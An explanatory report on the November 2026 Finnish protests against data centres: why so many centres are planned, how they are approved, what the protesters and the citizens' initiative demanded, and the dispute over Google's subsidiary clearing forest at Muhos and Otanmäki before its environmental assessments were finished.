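# The Finnish protests against data centres of November 2026

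## Why were so many data centres planned in Finland, and who decides on them?

On 7 November 2026 people marched in Helsinki and several other Finnish cities against the spread of data centres. The marches were part of a Europe-wide campaign but also had Finnish causes. Two months earlier Google had announced plans to invest at least €13 billion in digital infrastructure in Finland. It then came out that a Google subsidiary had cleared forest at Muhos, in the north, before completing the legally required environmental assessment. By autumn companies had plans for about 145 data centres in a country of fewer than six million people, and no single authority had decided how many there should be.

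### What a data centre is, and how AI changed its size

A data centre is a building or campus of computers that store data and run online services and AI models, with its own power supply and cooling. The computers turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so the cooling has to run whenever they do.

The industry states the size of a data centre in megawatts (MW), which measure the rate at which a site uses electricity. A terawatt-hour (TWh) measures energy used over time, and 1,000 MW running all year uses 8.76 TWh. Manner (2026), in *The data centre boom in Finland and its grid implications*, calculates that the biggest project planned in Finland in June 2026, at 560 MW, would use 4.9 TWh if it ran at full power all year. That is as much as 1.6 million electric cars use if each drives 15,000 kilometres. All of Finland draws about 10,000 MW.

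Until recently Finnish data centres were small. *Datakeskusten faktat ja fiktiot* (Pervilä and Kangasharju, 2026), a University of Helsinki report on common claims about the industry, puts their total draw in 2025 at about 285 MW, excluding cryptocurrency mining. Seventeen centres each served a single owner and averaged 3 MW. Another fourteen rented space to several customers and averaged 5 MW. Only two belonged to cloud companies, Google's at Hamina on the south coast and the AI company Nebius's at Mäntsälä, and each drew about 80 MW.

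AI has made data centres larger because training and running large models takes many power-hungry processors working together in one place. Pure Data Centres Group plans an AI campus at Seinäjoki in western Finland that could grow well beyond 550 MW, according to Power Technology's *Pure DC plans $1.72bn AI data centre campus in Finland* (2026). It would draw nearly twice as much power as all Finnish data centres combined did in 2025.

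The cost per megawatt has also risen. The French company Sesterce wants to put a 200 MW AI centre into a closed paper mill at Jämsä for €10 billion, or €50 million per megawatt, according to Daily Baltic's *French firm plans 10 billion euro AI data centre in Finland* (2026). Its chief executive described the future customer only as one of two leading AI laboratories. A year earlier, the industry association FDCA estimated €12 billion for 1,200 MW, or €10 million per megawatt, in *Datakeskustoimialan potentiaali Suomessa* (2025). The two sums may not cover the same things, but the price of AI processors would explain much of the gap.

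### What draws operators to Finland

Finland's cold climate is an advantage. Lehto explains in *Google to invest $15 billion in AI infrastructure and buy nuclear power* that winter temperatures at Google's new northern sites can fall well below minus 10 degrees Celsius, and that freezing air can provide much of the cooling the machinery needs. Pervilä and Kangasharju have studied how large data centres in cool climates can run all year without extra mechanical cooling.

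Low-carbon electricity is another attraction. Nuclear plants produce almost 40% of the electricity that Finland uses, and the country has built a great deal of wind power. But wind output varies widely. In 2026, by Manner's figures, wind farms with a combined capacity of 9,405 MW delivered an average of 2,241 MW, ranging from zero to 7,635 MW. Data centres draw power day and night, so even if an operator buys as much wind power over a year as its centre uses, on calm days the centre runs on whatever electricity is available from the grid.

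The role of electricity prices is harder to judge. Large operators mostly avoid price swings on the power exchange by signing long contracts directly with producers. Pervilä and Kangasharju use about €50 per megawatt-hour, or 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, as a reasonable estimate of the contract price. On 1 July 2026, data centres lost a tax advantage and moved to the general industrial rate, which added about 2.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, according to Converge Digest. A 100 MW centre running at full power would pay about €19 million more a year. Google announced its €13 billion investment ten weeks after the change, so the tax break cannot have been decisive for the largest investor.

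Spare grid capacity in Finland varies by region. Around Helsinki, Turku and Tampere, customers who need more than 10 MW have faced restrictions since 2025, and Pervilä and Kangasharju expect these to last into 2027. A new transmission line takes seven or eight years on average, while a company can build a data centre in one or two. Evertiq's *Finland blir nytt nav för datacenter* (2026) reports that a shortage of grid capacity could delay a centre planned at Laihela, near Vaasa on the west coast. The north, by contrast, produces more electricity than it uses, and Fingrid, which runs the national transmission grid, wants large consumers to go there.

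Land is easy to find on old industrial sites and new municipal plots. Google's Hamina centre occupies a former paper mill it bought in 2009. In eastern Finland, the municipality of Liperi has offered the operator Scale42 about nine hectares of a newly zoned industrial area, according to Ashish (2026), in *Scale42 Plans $936 Million AI Data Center in Finland, Europe*. Municipal goodwill also matters. Google's public page for its Muhos project, *Muhos data center* (2026), lists a skilled local workforce and a "business-friendly environment" among the reasons for choosing the location. Spare grid capacity is the main reason the biggest plans have moved north, where the sites are often forest.

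### How many projects there are, and how firm

On 8 October 2026, the public broadcaster Yle published *Suomeen rakenteilla 145 datakeskusta* (2026), or "145 data centres under construction in Finland". That headline is wrong, or at best very loose. Männikkö (2026), a Social Democratic district chairman, uses the same figure for centres that companies are planning in the opinion piece *Suomelta puuttuu datakeskushankkeiden kokonaiskuva*.

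Far fewer data centres were under construction than were planned. In November, Finland had 50 working data centres with a combined capacity of 368 MW, and at least 23 large ones were being built, according to *Datakeskukset tuovat talotekniikkaan kaivattua kasvua* (Laine, 2026), a post for an association of building-services contractors. Evertiq, citing a count by the newspaper Vasabladet, also reports 23 large projects under construction and roughly as many at an advanced stage of planning. If these counts and the figure of 145 cover the same set of projects, about a hundred were at an early stage or were little more than announcements.

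According to Manner's breakdown of 15 June 2026, 7,777 MW of data centre capacity was then planned. Of this, 2,446 MW, a little under a third, was reasonably certain because it had an investment decision or a known starting date. Another 3,310 MW was in planning, and 2,020 MW had got no further than a feasibility study. The reasonably certain capacity alone was more than eight times what Finland's data centres drew in 2025.

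Pervilä and Kangasharju think that lists of this kind are inherently misleading. A company applies for the most power it might ever want so that it won't have to apply again when it expands. It applies before it knows whether the demand will come, and it may apply in several countries at once but build in only one. Enquiries to Fingrid about connecting data centres have passed 50,000 MW, more than three times Finland's peak consumption of about 15,000 MW, and nobody expects anything like that to be built. A data centre also starts out using far less than its maximum power, and its use grows over years. Google's centre at Hamina opened in 2011 and took more than 13 years to reach 80 MW.

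Their warning about the lists is sound, but Hamina is a weaker guide to the future because it expanded before the rush for AI. Sesterce, for example, says it has already signed an agreement with a future customer for its centre at Jämsä. Forecasts have also risen. In September 2025 the industry association expected 1,200 MW by 2030 from investments already decided. In October 2026 the state-owned research centre VTT forecast between 1,953 and 3,368 MW, according to Helsinki Times' *Data centres set to consume nearly a fifth of Finland's electricity* (2026).

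The Confederation of Finnish Industries, the main employers' organisation, puts data-centre projects at all stages of planning and construction at about €80 billion, according to 凤凰网's *欧洲多国爆发抗议，要求暂停数据中心建设* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site. The investments that companies have actually decided on for completion in 2026–2028 come to less than half of that, even with wind farms and other clean-energy projects included. Demokraatti's *EK* (2026) gives the Confederation's figures for these investments as €4.9 billion in 2026, almost €14 billion in 2027 and just over €15 billion in 2028, with large data centres accounting for much of the rise.

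### Google's €13 billion

The largest single commitment came on 9 September 2026, when Google (2026) said it planned to invest at least €13 billion in Finland in 2027 and 2028, its largest single investment in Europe. The money is for data centres and supporting infrastructure in Hamina, where Google already has a centre, and in the northern municipalities of Kajaani, Muhos and Vaala. Three new data centres are planned, as Digi.no's *Google investerer 140 milliarder i datasentre i Finland* (2026) and Lehto both state, and in Google's announcement the head of Fingrid welcomes new projects in all three northern municipalities. Some later reports mention only two, possibly because the dispute over forest clearing concerns only Muhos and Otanmäki, the site in Kajaani.

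Google also agreed to buy up to half the output of the Loviisa nuclear power plant for 22 years. The plant supplies about a tenth of Finland's electricity. Google says the plant could not have run beyond 2030 without investment to extend its life.

According to the announcement, Google worked with Fingrid and with Business Finland, the government's agency for promoting investment, to find sites where the grid could take the load. Prime Minister Petteri Orpo added a statement calling attracting further investment "a top priority". State bodies had therefore helped to steer the project before residents had any formal chance to comment. Baxtel's *Finland Data Center Market* reports that by late October work at Muhos and Otanmäki had stopped and Google had apologised.

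### How a data centre gets approved

A company first secures land. If the owner is private, the two sides agree on a deal and the neighbours have no say. At Jämsä, work inside the old mill began while Sesterce was still negotiating to buy the site. If the municipality owns the land, its elected bodies decide whether to sell or lease it, and residents can influence them only as voters.

Next, the municipality draws up a zoning plan that sets out what may be built where, and the municipal council votes on it. Residents can comment while the plan is being drafted, object to the finished proposal and appeal to an administrative court. This stage is the best opportunity for anyone who wants to keep data centres out of a place entirely, but it can pass unnoticed. Liperi zoned its industrial area to attract large projects in general, and under such a plan the council may make the main decision on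 land use before any data-centre company has appeared.

Municipalities have economic reasons to approve data centres. The head of Janakkala, Riikka Moilanen, expects a planned centre to bring in about €500,000 a year in property tax, as well as rent for the land and jobs during construction, according to InternetUA's *У Фінляндії зростає критика дата-центрів через споживання електроенергії* (2026), which retells a report by Yle News. Sakari Bister, an organiser of the protest movement Rein in the Data Centres, says in The Break—Down's *Finland's Data Centre Protests* (2026) that municipalities short of money may see a data centre as their last hope, and that plans do not always go through the usual public consultation.

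By law, a large project also needs an environmental impact assessment (EIA) before it goes ahead. The developer commissions and pays for the assessment, which begins with a scoping document setting out the alternatives and effects to be studied and ends with a full report. The public can comment on both. The Licensing and Supervision Agency, a state authority, oversees the process and gives its conclusion on the report. According to Microsoft's *Espoo datacenter project updates*, the company presented the scoping document for its three sites west of Helsinki at public meetings in Espoo, Vihti and Kirkkonummi between May and August 2023, and took questions and comments.

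The assessment is meant to inform the authorities about the likely damage, and the option of not building, before they grant permits. It does not itself approve or reject anything. If a developer has already felled the forest, the assessment loses much of its purpose.

The municipality grants the building permit, but a large centre usually also needs an environmental permit from another authority, mainly because of its backup generators, most of which still burn fossil fuel. People affected by the project can comment on the environmental permit application. Developers sometimes start work on a site before they have the building permit. In the Vaasa area, Microsoft began pre-construction work in mid-July 2026 and was still applying for building permits from Vaasa and the neighbouring municipality of Mustasaari on 12 August, according to its *Vaasa datacenter project updates* (2026). Such early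 work can be lawful, but how far a developer may go with it before the assessment is complete became the central question at Muhos.

Finally, the centre needs electricity, which for the largest sites means an agreement with Fingrid. Residents have no part in that agreement, although a new power line would go through its own planning process. Fingrid handles requests in the order in which they arrive, without political guidance on which customers to prioritise. Pervilä and Kangasharju point out that a speculative data centre that applied early can therefore be ahead of a smaller but more certain factory in the queue. If Fingrid builds a line and the data centre is never built, or is built at a fraction of the planned size, the other customers pay for the line.

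### Nobody decides on the total

None of these bodies is responsible for how many data centres the country has. Moilanen said that Janakkala looks at permits and local environmental effects, while others decide whether there is enough electricity and what it costs. In Forssa, earthworks have begun for a centre that could eventually use about 8% of the country's electricity. The town's manager relied on Fingrid's assurance that there would be enough. But Fingrid can only say what the grid can carry and suggest better locations, and it has no mandate to choose between a data centre and a steelworks.

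The government has influence through taxes and Business Finland, and in 2025 it commissioned a national plan. The plan, summarised in the OECD's *National Roadmap for Data Centres* (2026), proposes national objectives and links the location of centres to grid capacity and fossil-free power. It favours "high-value" projects, meaning those that bring investment, jobs and tax revenue and help to organise electricity production. One criterion is registration with a Finnish authority "to be designated separately", according to *Roadmap for Finnish data centres*, a summary by Metsähallitus, the state enterprise that manages public land. The plan gives nobody the power to reject projects that don't meet its criteria. New legislation was in preparation by November.

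Critics who agree on little else have pointed to this gap. Bister complains that municipalities grant rights to build without looking at national electricity use. Männikkö says he does not oppose data centres, and lists investment, jobs, tax revenue and waste heat among their benefits. But before the number of projects grows further, he wants the state to commission an independent estimate of what they would all cost and bring in together.

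## What happened on 7 November 2026, who organised it and what did they demand?

On Saturday 7 November, protesters took the complaint that nobody decides on the total to the Finnish parliament, which could put somebody in charge. The marchers left the Railway Square in central Helsinki at about 1 pm and ended with an event at Parliament House, according to Kaleva's *Yli tuhat ihmistä osoitti mieltä datakeskuksia vastaan Helsingissä* (2026), a report by the news agency STT. Tiedonantaja's *Yli tuhat ihmistä marssidatakeskuksia vastaan* (2026) adds that on the way they passed Google's office on Arkadiankatu, a street beside the parliament buildings. Police told STT that the march was peaceful.

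Some protesters carried placards demanding an end to the destruction of forests. Other placards called Finland the land of thousands of *datakusetus*, a play on its nickname, the land of thousands of lakes. The word is a pun on *datakeskus*, "data centre", and *kusetus*, slang for a swindle.

Sommer Ackerman, who coordinates a youth policy group at the nature organisation Luontoliitto, told STT that people were frustrated and angry and that nobody had asked them anything. The last claim is too strong if taken literally, because residents can comment on zoning plans and environmental assessments, and some have. But nobody had asked the public how many data centres the country should have.

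### How many people took part

STT also reported protests that day in Tampere, Turku, Oulu and Jyväskylä. In Oulu, a long line of people walked through the city centre. Iiris Huotari used a megaphone to lead them in chanting "The forests belong to us, not to companies!", according to *Stop datakeskuksille!* (Kontro, 2026) in the local newspaper. Huotari wanted a broad discussion of how data centres could affect nature and people.

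| Place | Estimate | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Helsinki | about 1,300 at most | Police |
| Helsinki | about 1,500 | Organisers |
| Tampere | about 500 | Ackerman, for the organisers |
| Oulu | about 150 | Ackerman, for the organisers |
| Oulu | more than 100 | Kontro |
| All of Finland | about 3,000 | Organisers, in Tiedonantaja |

The two Helsinki figures don't necessarily conflict. The police estimated the crowd at its largest, while the organisers may have counted everyone who joined at some point.

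The national total is less certain. The organisers' other figures imply that about 850 people protested in Turku, Jyväskylä and everywhere else combined, but no separate count for those places confirms this. If the organisers overestimated turnout nationally by the same proportion as they may have in Helsinki, the total was about 2,600. A reasonable guess is between 2,000 and 3,000.

The low turnout in Oulu is a little surprising, because Oulu is the nearest large city to Muhos. Tampere has only slightly more inhabitants, but its protest was about three times as big. The groups behind the protests may be stronger in the south, or some people around Oulu may want the jobs and tax revenue that Google's project would bring.

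International reports were misleading about where the protests took place. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Backlash Spreads Across Europe With Data Center Protests* (2026), a Bloomberg story that cites Yle for its Finnish information, mentions Helsinki and "several smaller towns". But Tampere, Turku, Oulu and Jyväskylä, where protests were held, are the four largest cities outside the Helsinki region. The protests were therefore mostly urban, although the largest new data centre sites are in the countryside.

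### The European campaign

Stop Dirty Data Centres, a coalition of local democracy and climate groups, set the date by calling for protests across Europe on 6 and 7 November. *Basta de centros de datos*, the Spanish version of the call, is directed against polluting "hyperscale" centres, the very large sites that serve cloud and AI companies. The campaign's slogan appears there in more than a dozen languages, including Breton and Welsh but not Finnish, which suggests that the Finnish groups joined a campaign that others had designed. According to InternetUA, groups from Scotland to Spain took part and wanted construction to pause until people had decided democratically how AI and data centres should serve them. About 2,000 people marched in Dublin, more than in Helsinki. In Amsterdam, about 500 demonstrators entered the building site of a data centre for Microsoft on 6 November. Microsoft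 said it respected peaceful protest but not actions that broke the law or put people at risk.

### Who organised the Helsinki march

STT named seven organisers. Four of them work mainly on nature or the climate:

- Luontoliitto is a nature organisation for children and young people. It had also been a main organiser of a protest in October.
- Metsäliike, the "Forest Movement", campaigns against logging in valuable forests.
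- Elokapina is the Finnish branch of Extinction Rebellion, which uses civil disobedience to press for faster action on climate change.
- Maan ystävät is the Finnish member of Friends of the Earth, and combines environmental campaigning with work on global inequality.

The other three were Rein in the Data Centres, which runs a citizens' initiative for tighter regulation; Emilia, a left-wing group; and Aseistakieltäytyjäliitto, the union of conscientious objectors. The union supports people who refuse military service, which is compulsory for Finnish men, and opposes militarism. Of the seven groups, it has the least obvious connection with data centres.

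These are mostly environmental and left-wing groups. No political party, trade union or residents' association from a planned site was on STT's list. The wider movement may have been more varied. Sakari Bister of Rein in the Data Centres told The Break—Down that the movement had brought together young art students in the city and older couples in rural eastern Finland, and that there were now dozens of local petitions and initiatives. Bister helps to run the movement and so is not an independent source, but local petitions are at least a sign of support outside the organisations that called the march.

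Bister's objections go beyond the lack of rules, so better permits alone will not resolve them. In the same interview, Bister links the enthusiasm for Google's money to the government's spending cuts and says that data centres are now being built "for almost no real value", with an AI bubble likely to burst. Google, the biggest investor, has agreed to buy nuclear power for 22 years, which suggests that it expects demand to last, though it could be wrong.

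### What they demanded

The fullest account of the demands is in Tiedonantaja, the newspaper of the Communist Party of Finland. The protesters wanted the authorities to:

- freeze data-centre projects until regulation of the industry is in order
- coordinate the permits for data centres at national level
- limit the total number of data centres
- impose substantial sanctions on companies that cause environmental destruction
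- secure the supply of electricity and prevent its price from rising.

The main demand was a freeze, but its scope is unclear. Stopping large centres already under construction would cost far more, and raise harder legal questions, than refusing new permits to early-stage projects. Euronews' *Protests across Europe to call for freeze on new large data centres* (2026) describes the European demand as limited to new and large centres, but STT's account of the Helsinki demand doesn't mention this limit. STT also headed part of its report "No data centres anywhere", which goes further than any of the listed demands.

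It is also unclear when a freeze would end. The government was already preparing a bill, so a freeze "until regulation is in order" might last a few months if that bill were enough. It could last for years if the protesters also wanted a national limit and a new permit system. Municipalities decide on zoning and building permits, so a national freeze would probably need its own law.

Limiting the number of centres would do little by itself to limit electricity use, because the largest planned project could draw as much power as nearly 190 of Finland's small single-owner centres. A limit in megawatts would address the concern about electricity better.

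National coordination of permits is the easiest demand to justify, because it addresses a gap that local officials and data centre supporters also recognise. No permit rule can guarantee that electricity prices won't rise, since they also depend on the weather, other industries and how much new generating capacity companies build.

### The citizens' initiative

Rein in the Data Centres began in mid-September as a citizens' initiative, a proposal that parliament must take up if at least 50,000 voters sign it. According to KU (2026), a newspaper close to the Left Alliance, local politicians from that party wrote the initiative. They come from around the country, and their party is to the left of the Social Democrats.

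The initiative's demands are milder than the march's. It proposes legal conditions for connecting data centres to the grid and operating them, and a separate fee. *Kansa vaatii sähkösyöppöjä datakeskuksia kuriin* (Hämäläinen, 2026) lists the main conditions: data centres would have to take grid capacity into account, install backup power and use their waste heat. The fee would compensate for environmental damage and resource use, and a share of it would go directly to local communities and to restoring nature nearby.

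A company that met these conditions and paid the fee could still build, so someone could sign the initiative without wanting a freeze or a limit on the number of centres. The signatures therefore do not measure support for either.

The demands take Ireland as their model. According to them, rapid growth in data centres there overloaded the transmission grid and raised prices for consumers, and the Irish regulator responded with strict conditions, including backup power and the ability to reduce consumption when the grid is short of power. Ireland is a useful example of regulation, but its situation is more extreme than Finland's. Data centres used 23% of Ireland's electricity in 2025, according to official figures cited by InternetUA, against about 2% in Finland. Ireland is more comparable to what Finland could become if a large share of the planned centres are built.

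Signatures came in very quickly:

| Date in 2026 | Signatures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 16 September | 10,000 in less than a day | KU |
| 17 September | more than 36,000 | Hämäläinen |
| 18 September | at least 50,000 | STT |
| 22 October | more than 96,400 | Common Dreams |

Bister says that the petition opened two days before the news about Muhos broke, although the headline of the last of these reports, Common Dreams' *Finnish Petition Demands Data Center Regulation After Google Felled 250,000 Trees* (2026), could give the impression that it was a response to the felling. According to Bister, Google's €13 billion announcement and the stream of other plans prompted it. At least the first 10,000 people had therefore signed before they could have read about the felled trees. The news from Muhos probably helped afterwards, but more than half of the 96,400 signatures came in the first three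 days or so.

The authors told KU that the speed showed concern across party lines, but speed alone can't show that because signatures don't record how people vote. The total is still large, at a little over 2% of Finnish voters and more than 30 times the organisers' estimate of turnout at the protests on 7 November.

The initiative can achieve only a limited amount before the next election, in April 2027. It asks the government to start drafting legislation, so even if parliament approved it, the content of the law would still have to be worked out. Parliament can also reject it. Unfinished citizens' initiatives lapse at the end of the parliamentary term, according to Maaseudun Tulevaisuus' *Datakeskusten sääntelyä vaativa kansalaisaloite etenee eduskuntaan* (2026). If parliament hasn't dealt with this one by the election, its supporters will have to start a new one.

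### The protests before and after the march

The first protests took place on 29 August, eleven days before Google's announcement, when opponents held five along the route of Harjulinja, a power line linked to other disputed projects. These local protests were about what would be built near people's homes. Google's plans and the news from Muhos then gave people in different parts of the country a common target. On Monday 12 October, about 100 people protested at Google's office. The Helsinki march less than four weeks later was more than ten times as large, helped by a Saturday date, a wider group of organisers and the European campaign.

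The movement protested in Helsinki again on 6 December, Finland's Independence Day, with the Swedish climate activist Greta Thunberg. The New Finland's *Greta Thunberg arrives in Finland for Independence Day data centre protest* (2026) reports that she had arrived in Turku by ferry two days earlier. Several hundred people walked from the University of Helsinki to the Market Square, next to the Presidential Palace, according to Life.ru's *Грета Тунберг вышла на митинг против строительства дата-центров в Хельсинки* (2026), a Russian report that relays Yle. Life.ru receives Russian state funding, but its figure is consistent with the "hundreds" in 24 Orë's *Mijëra njerëz në rrugët e Helsinkit në Ditën e Pavarësisë* (2026), an Albanian-language report.

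Thunberg told the crowd that people around the world supported their demands and that there was still time to change things. She finished by shouting a slogan in Finnish against data centres. Life.ru reported no clashes or mass arrests.

The crowd was smaller than in November, even with Thunberg there, but support was not necessarily falling. Independence Day is a public holiday with several rival demonstrations, and some people who might have joined the data-centre protest could have been at the anti-fascist march in Helsinki instead. 24 Orë puts that march at about 3,500 people and a nationalist procession the same day at about 1,000.

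## What did Google do at Muhos and Otanmäki, and was it lawful?

The marchers who carried placards against the destruction of forests had in mind Google's recent felling at Muhos and at Otanmäki, about 100 kilometres to the south-east. Its subsidiary Tuike Finland Oy cleared more than 500 hectares of forest at the two sites before it had completed the environmental impact assessments. In October 2026 the Licensing and Supervision Agency told the company to stop. Google stopped and apologised, but said it had believed it was acting lawfully. Police then opened a criminal investigation, which so far concerns drainage at Muhos more than the felling.

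### How far the assessments had got

Tuike Finland had started both assessments in 2025. It planned eight server buildings on 405 hectares at Otanmäki, according to Luonnonvarakeskus' *Kajaani-Otanmäki Palvelinkeskus -hankkeen YVA-arviointiohjelma* (2025), a comment by Finland's natural resources institute on the scoping document. It planned nine on about 571 hectares at Muhos, according to the institute's comment on that project, *Lausuntopyyntö Tuike Finland Oy:n Muhoksen palvelinkeskushankkeen YVA-ohjelmasta* (2025).

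The regional state authority, Pohjois-Pohjanmaan ELY-keskus, was considering the Muhos scoping document by 29 September 2025, the date of its public notice (*YVA-kuulutus*, 2025). It gave its opinion two months later (*Yhteysviranomaisen lausunto ympäristövaikutusten arviointiohjelmasta*, 2025). This completed only the first stage, and Tuike Finland still had to write the full report. The Licensing and Supervision Agency, a new national authority, began work in January 2026 and took over supervision. In October it still expected the reports for both sites by the end of the year.

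Google began its assessments but cleared the land before finishing them. Sakari Bister of Rein in the Data Centres told The Break—Down, not quite accurately, that the company had cut down the forest without conducting the evaluation the law requires.

### How the clearing came to light

The first sign of trouble on the land Google had bought at Muhos came in late summer, when the people running the site struggled with run-off from heavy rain. Uusitalo (2026), in *Muhoksen kunta tiesi, että datakeskustyömaa oli vaikeuksissa hulevesien kanssa jo elokuussa*, quotes an email of 12 August from the municipal manager, Kimmo Hinno, to the municipality's technical director, Mikko Kari. Hinno wrote that someone from Google's site had been in touch about some trouble with stormwater, and that it was presumably the municipality's job to direct the water away safely. Kari later told the news agency STT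 that he had trusted the developer to plan and carry out the work.

The municipality therefore knew about the problem roughly a month before the public did. According to Demokraatti's *LVV* (2026), the state authority also received a report in August of water carrying soil from the site into the Oulujoki, the river that flows from Muhos to Oulu.

These dates show that work at Muhos was well under way before Google announced its investment on 9 September. The introduction to the interview in The Break—Down wrongly describes Google as starting the groundwork after the announcement. The Muhos site had already been in difficulty for at least four weeks when the prime minister welcomed the investment.

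Journalists began to report suspicions of illegal felling in September, according to Demokraatti's *Viranomainen pysäytti Googlen työmaat Muhoksella ja Kajaanissa* (2026). Bister's account implies that the first news appeared around 17 or 18 September. On 18 September the agency asked Tuike Finland, the municipality of Muhos, the city of Kajaani and the two municipalities' building inspectors to explain what had happened.

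The same month, Tuike Finland notified the agency of about nine kilometres of new drainage ditches, most of which it had already dug. The company should have given notice at least 60 days before starting (Koskela 2026, *LVV on tehnyt poliisille tutkintapyynnön Googlen Muhoksen datakeskushankkeesta*).

### The halt

On 6 October the agency told Tuike Finland to stop work at both sites immediately, and by 23 October at the latest, until the assessments were complete. According to the agency's announcement (Lupa- ja valvontavirasto, 2026), the company had already removed trees, stripped topsoil, built site roads and storage areas, altered ditches and culverts, and made arrangements for stormwater.

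All of that had to stop, along with quarrying, crushing rock and moving earth. Tuike Finland could continue design work, measurements, soil surveys and other work that had little effect and was easy to reverse.

The agency issued this as a *kehotus*, a formal call to comply, under section 32 of the Environmental Impact Assessment Act, though English-language reports usually describe it as an order. The company had until 14 October to respond and say whether it would comply. The agency preferred the company to correct the situation voluntarily. If the company refused, the agency would consider compulsory measures, which it could back with the threat of a fine.

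Google complied by the deadline, though the two reports differ on the date. *Google vastasi viranomaiselle* (Koskela, 2026) reported on 12 October that the company had suspended work at both sites but reserved the right to do "stabilisation work" with the agency's permission. *Finnish police open investigation into Google's Muhos data centre site* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing Yle, dates the confirmation to 14 October.

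### How much forest Google cleared

The figures for area come from Google, which confirmed them to Yle, according to Demokraatti's *Esitutkinta ympäristön turmelemisesta Googlen datakeskustyömaalla* (2026). The tree numbers are campaigners' estimates, which InternetUA's *У Фінляндії розслідують вирубку лісу для датацентру Google* (2026) repeats from the Guardian.

| | Muhos | Otanmäki | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
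| Planned site | about 571 ha | 405 ha | Luonnonvarakeskus |
| Forest cleared | 330 ha | just under 200 ha | Google, in Demokraatti |
| Share of the site | about 58% | just under half | Calculated from the rows above |
| Trees felled | 250,000 | 150,000 | Campaigners, in InternetUA |

The two tree estimates both imply about 750 or 760 trees per hectare, so the campaigners probably multiplied the cleared area by a typical density instead of counting stumps. That method is reasonable, but it makes the tree estimates less certain than the areas.

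The estimates add up to 400,000 trees for the two sites. Some accounts give this total for Muhos alone. Bister's answer in The Break—Down reads that way, although the introduction to the same interview correctly gives the total for both sites. If Google had felled 400,000 trees at Muhos, the forest there would have had more than 1,200 trees per hectare, about 60% more than the campaigners' estimate implies.

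### Does felling a forest count as starting a data centre?

Finnish forest owners regularly fell trees without an environmental impact assessment. Before ordinary felling they file a forest use notification under the Forest Act, which is not a permit application. According to Demokraatti, Google relied on such notifications and on section 109 of the Building Act, and believed that the two laws together allowed both the felling and the preparatory work.

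There is some logic to this, because a neighbouring owner with no plans for a data centre could have filed the same kind of notice and felled the same kind of trees. If felling is ordinary forestry regardless of what the owner plans to do with the land afterwards, Tuike Finland did not have to wait for the assessment before cutting.

The agency looks at what the work does to the site. It believes the assessment has to come before essential preparatory work as well as before the permits. Tommi Muilu, who heads the agency's environmental department, said that the work at the two sites had already changed the environment, and that its effects were among those the assessment was supposed to identify. He added that large-scale preparation could weaken the assessment's influence on the project and leave less room to consider alternatives or prevent harm.

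At Otanmäki, for example, the assessment was to compare constructing all eight buildings at once with constructing them one at a time. Building in stages could have left part of the forest standing for years, perhaps permanently if demand for computing fell short. Much of that advantage was lost once the company had felled nearly 200 hectares.

Felling can also make it harder to establish what was there before. The natural resources institute's comment on Muhos focused on game animals. If surveyors had not finished their fieldwork before the felling, they can no longer observe how those animals used the forest.

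The agency's exceptions allow a company to drill a few holes to test the soil, because the effects are small and the ground soon recovers. They don't cover clearing hundreds of hectares of forest, which takes decades to grow back. On this view, it matters little whether the felling also counts as forestry under another law.

For most of the work, the agency's reading is more convincing. The forestry argument covers the felling at most, because stripping topsoil and building storage areas for a construction site are not forestry. By relying on the Building Act for the preparatory work, Google also comes close to conceding that this work was part of the construction project. A notice under one law does not normally release a company from its duties under another. Felling on its own is more open to dispute, particularly on a small scale, but Tuike Finland felled trees over more than half of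 the Muhos site and then prepared the ground.

Still, this is the view of a supervising authority, not a court judgment. The agency formed it from the explanations it had requested in September, before it received Google's formal reply to the call. Because Google complied, the agency did not have to begin the compulsory procedure, in which Google could have contested the agency's interpretation.

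The law required Tuike Finland to give notice 60 days before starting the drainage, but the company gave it after digging most of the ditches. That was too late whether the ditches served forestry or construction. On 22 October the agency said that the company also had to apply for a permit under the Water Act. The drainage is the clearest case of Google failing to follow the rules, although a late notice does not by itself prove a crime.

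### What the police are investigating

Oulu police were looking into the case before the agency asked them to. On 7 October, Kaleva's *IL* (2026), citing the tabloid Iltalehti, reported that police had begun a preliminary inquiry to determine whether there was reason to suspect a crime. By 14 October, they had received two requests for an investigation, according to *Oulun poliisille on tehty kaksi tutkintapyyntöä Googlen Muhos-hankkeesta* (Kemppainen, 2026).

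The agency announced its own request on 22 October but would not disclose its allegations, because the law on public documents makes the request confidential. The next day Koskela (2026), in *Googlen Muhos-hankkeesta yhteensä kolme tutkintapyyntöä poliisille*, counted three requests, at least one of them over an alleged breach of the Water Act.

Police announced a criminal investigation on 29 October. By then they had received five requests for an investigation, which they are handling together. The suspected offence is *ympäristön turmeleminen*, which Telecompaper's *Finnish police probe potential environmental degradation at Google data centre project site* translates as "environmental degradation". The police said preliminary information pointed to ambiguities and deficiencies in the site's drainage and water management. They could add other suspected offences later.

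The police announcement concerned the preparatory work at Muhos in general, and the only specific problems it mentioned were drainage and water management. It did not cover Otanmäki, where the agency had also stopped the work. InternetUA's headline instead describes an investigation into the felling of a forest. The agency may also have raised the felling in its confidential request, so the investigation could still widen.

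Under the Finnish Criminal Code, environmental degradation has long carried a fine or up to two years in prison. The aggravated offence, which police have not named in this case, has carried between four months and six years. A company could also be fined up to €850,000. EU countries had until May 2026 to toughen penalties for serious environmental crimes, so the maximum for the most recent work may be higher. A fine at the old maximum would be trivial beside a €13 billion investment, and a delay of several months would probably cost Google more.

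Opening an investigation means police have reason to suspect a crime. Prosecutors decide afterwards whether to bring charges, and only a court can find anyone guilty. Campaigners and some reporters already write of "illegal deforestation", which is an understandable summary of the agency's position, but no court has reached that conclusion. The police have so far said more about ditches than about trees. They aim to finish the investigation during 2027 and planned to give more information in December, Stanciuc reports.

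### Did Google know the rules?

Antti Järvinen, the head of Google in Finland, apologised for the felling but said that the company had acted on its best understanding of the law at the time, according to InternetUA. But Bister told The Break—Down that emails and messages had shown that Google was aware of the law and felled the trees anyway.

Tuike Finland knew that its data centres needed an assessment, because it had been working on one for each site since 2025. But the published evidence does not establish the more important point, that it knew the felling had to wait.

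The best available evidence of what Google knew is in documents that STT obtained through a freedom of information request. According to Uusitalo, people at Google worried that following the authorities' guidance could delay the project. They must have known about the guidance, but their worry alone doesn't prove that Google knowingly broke the law, because they may still have intended to follow the guidance or believed that it went beyond what the law requires.

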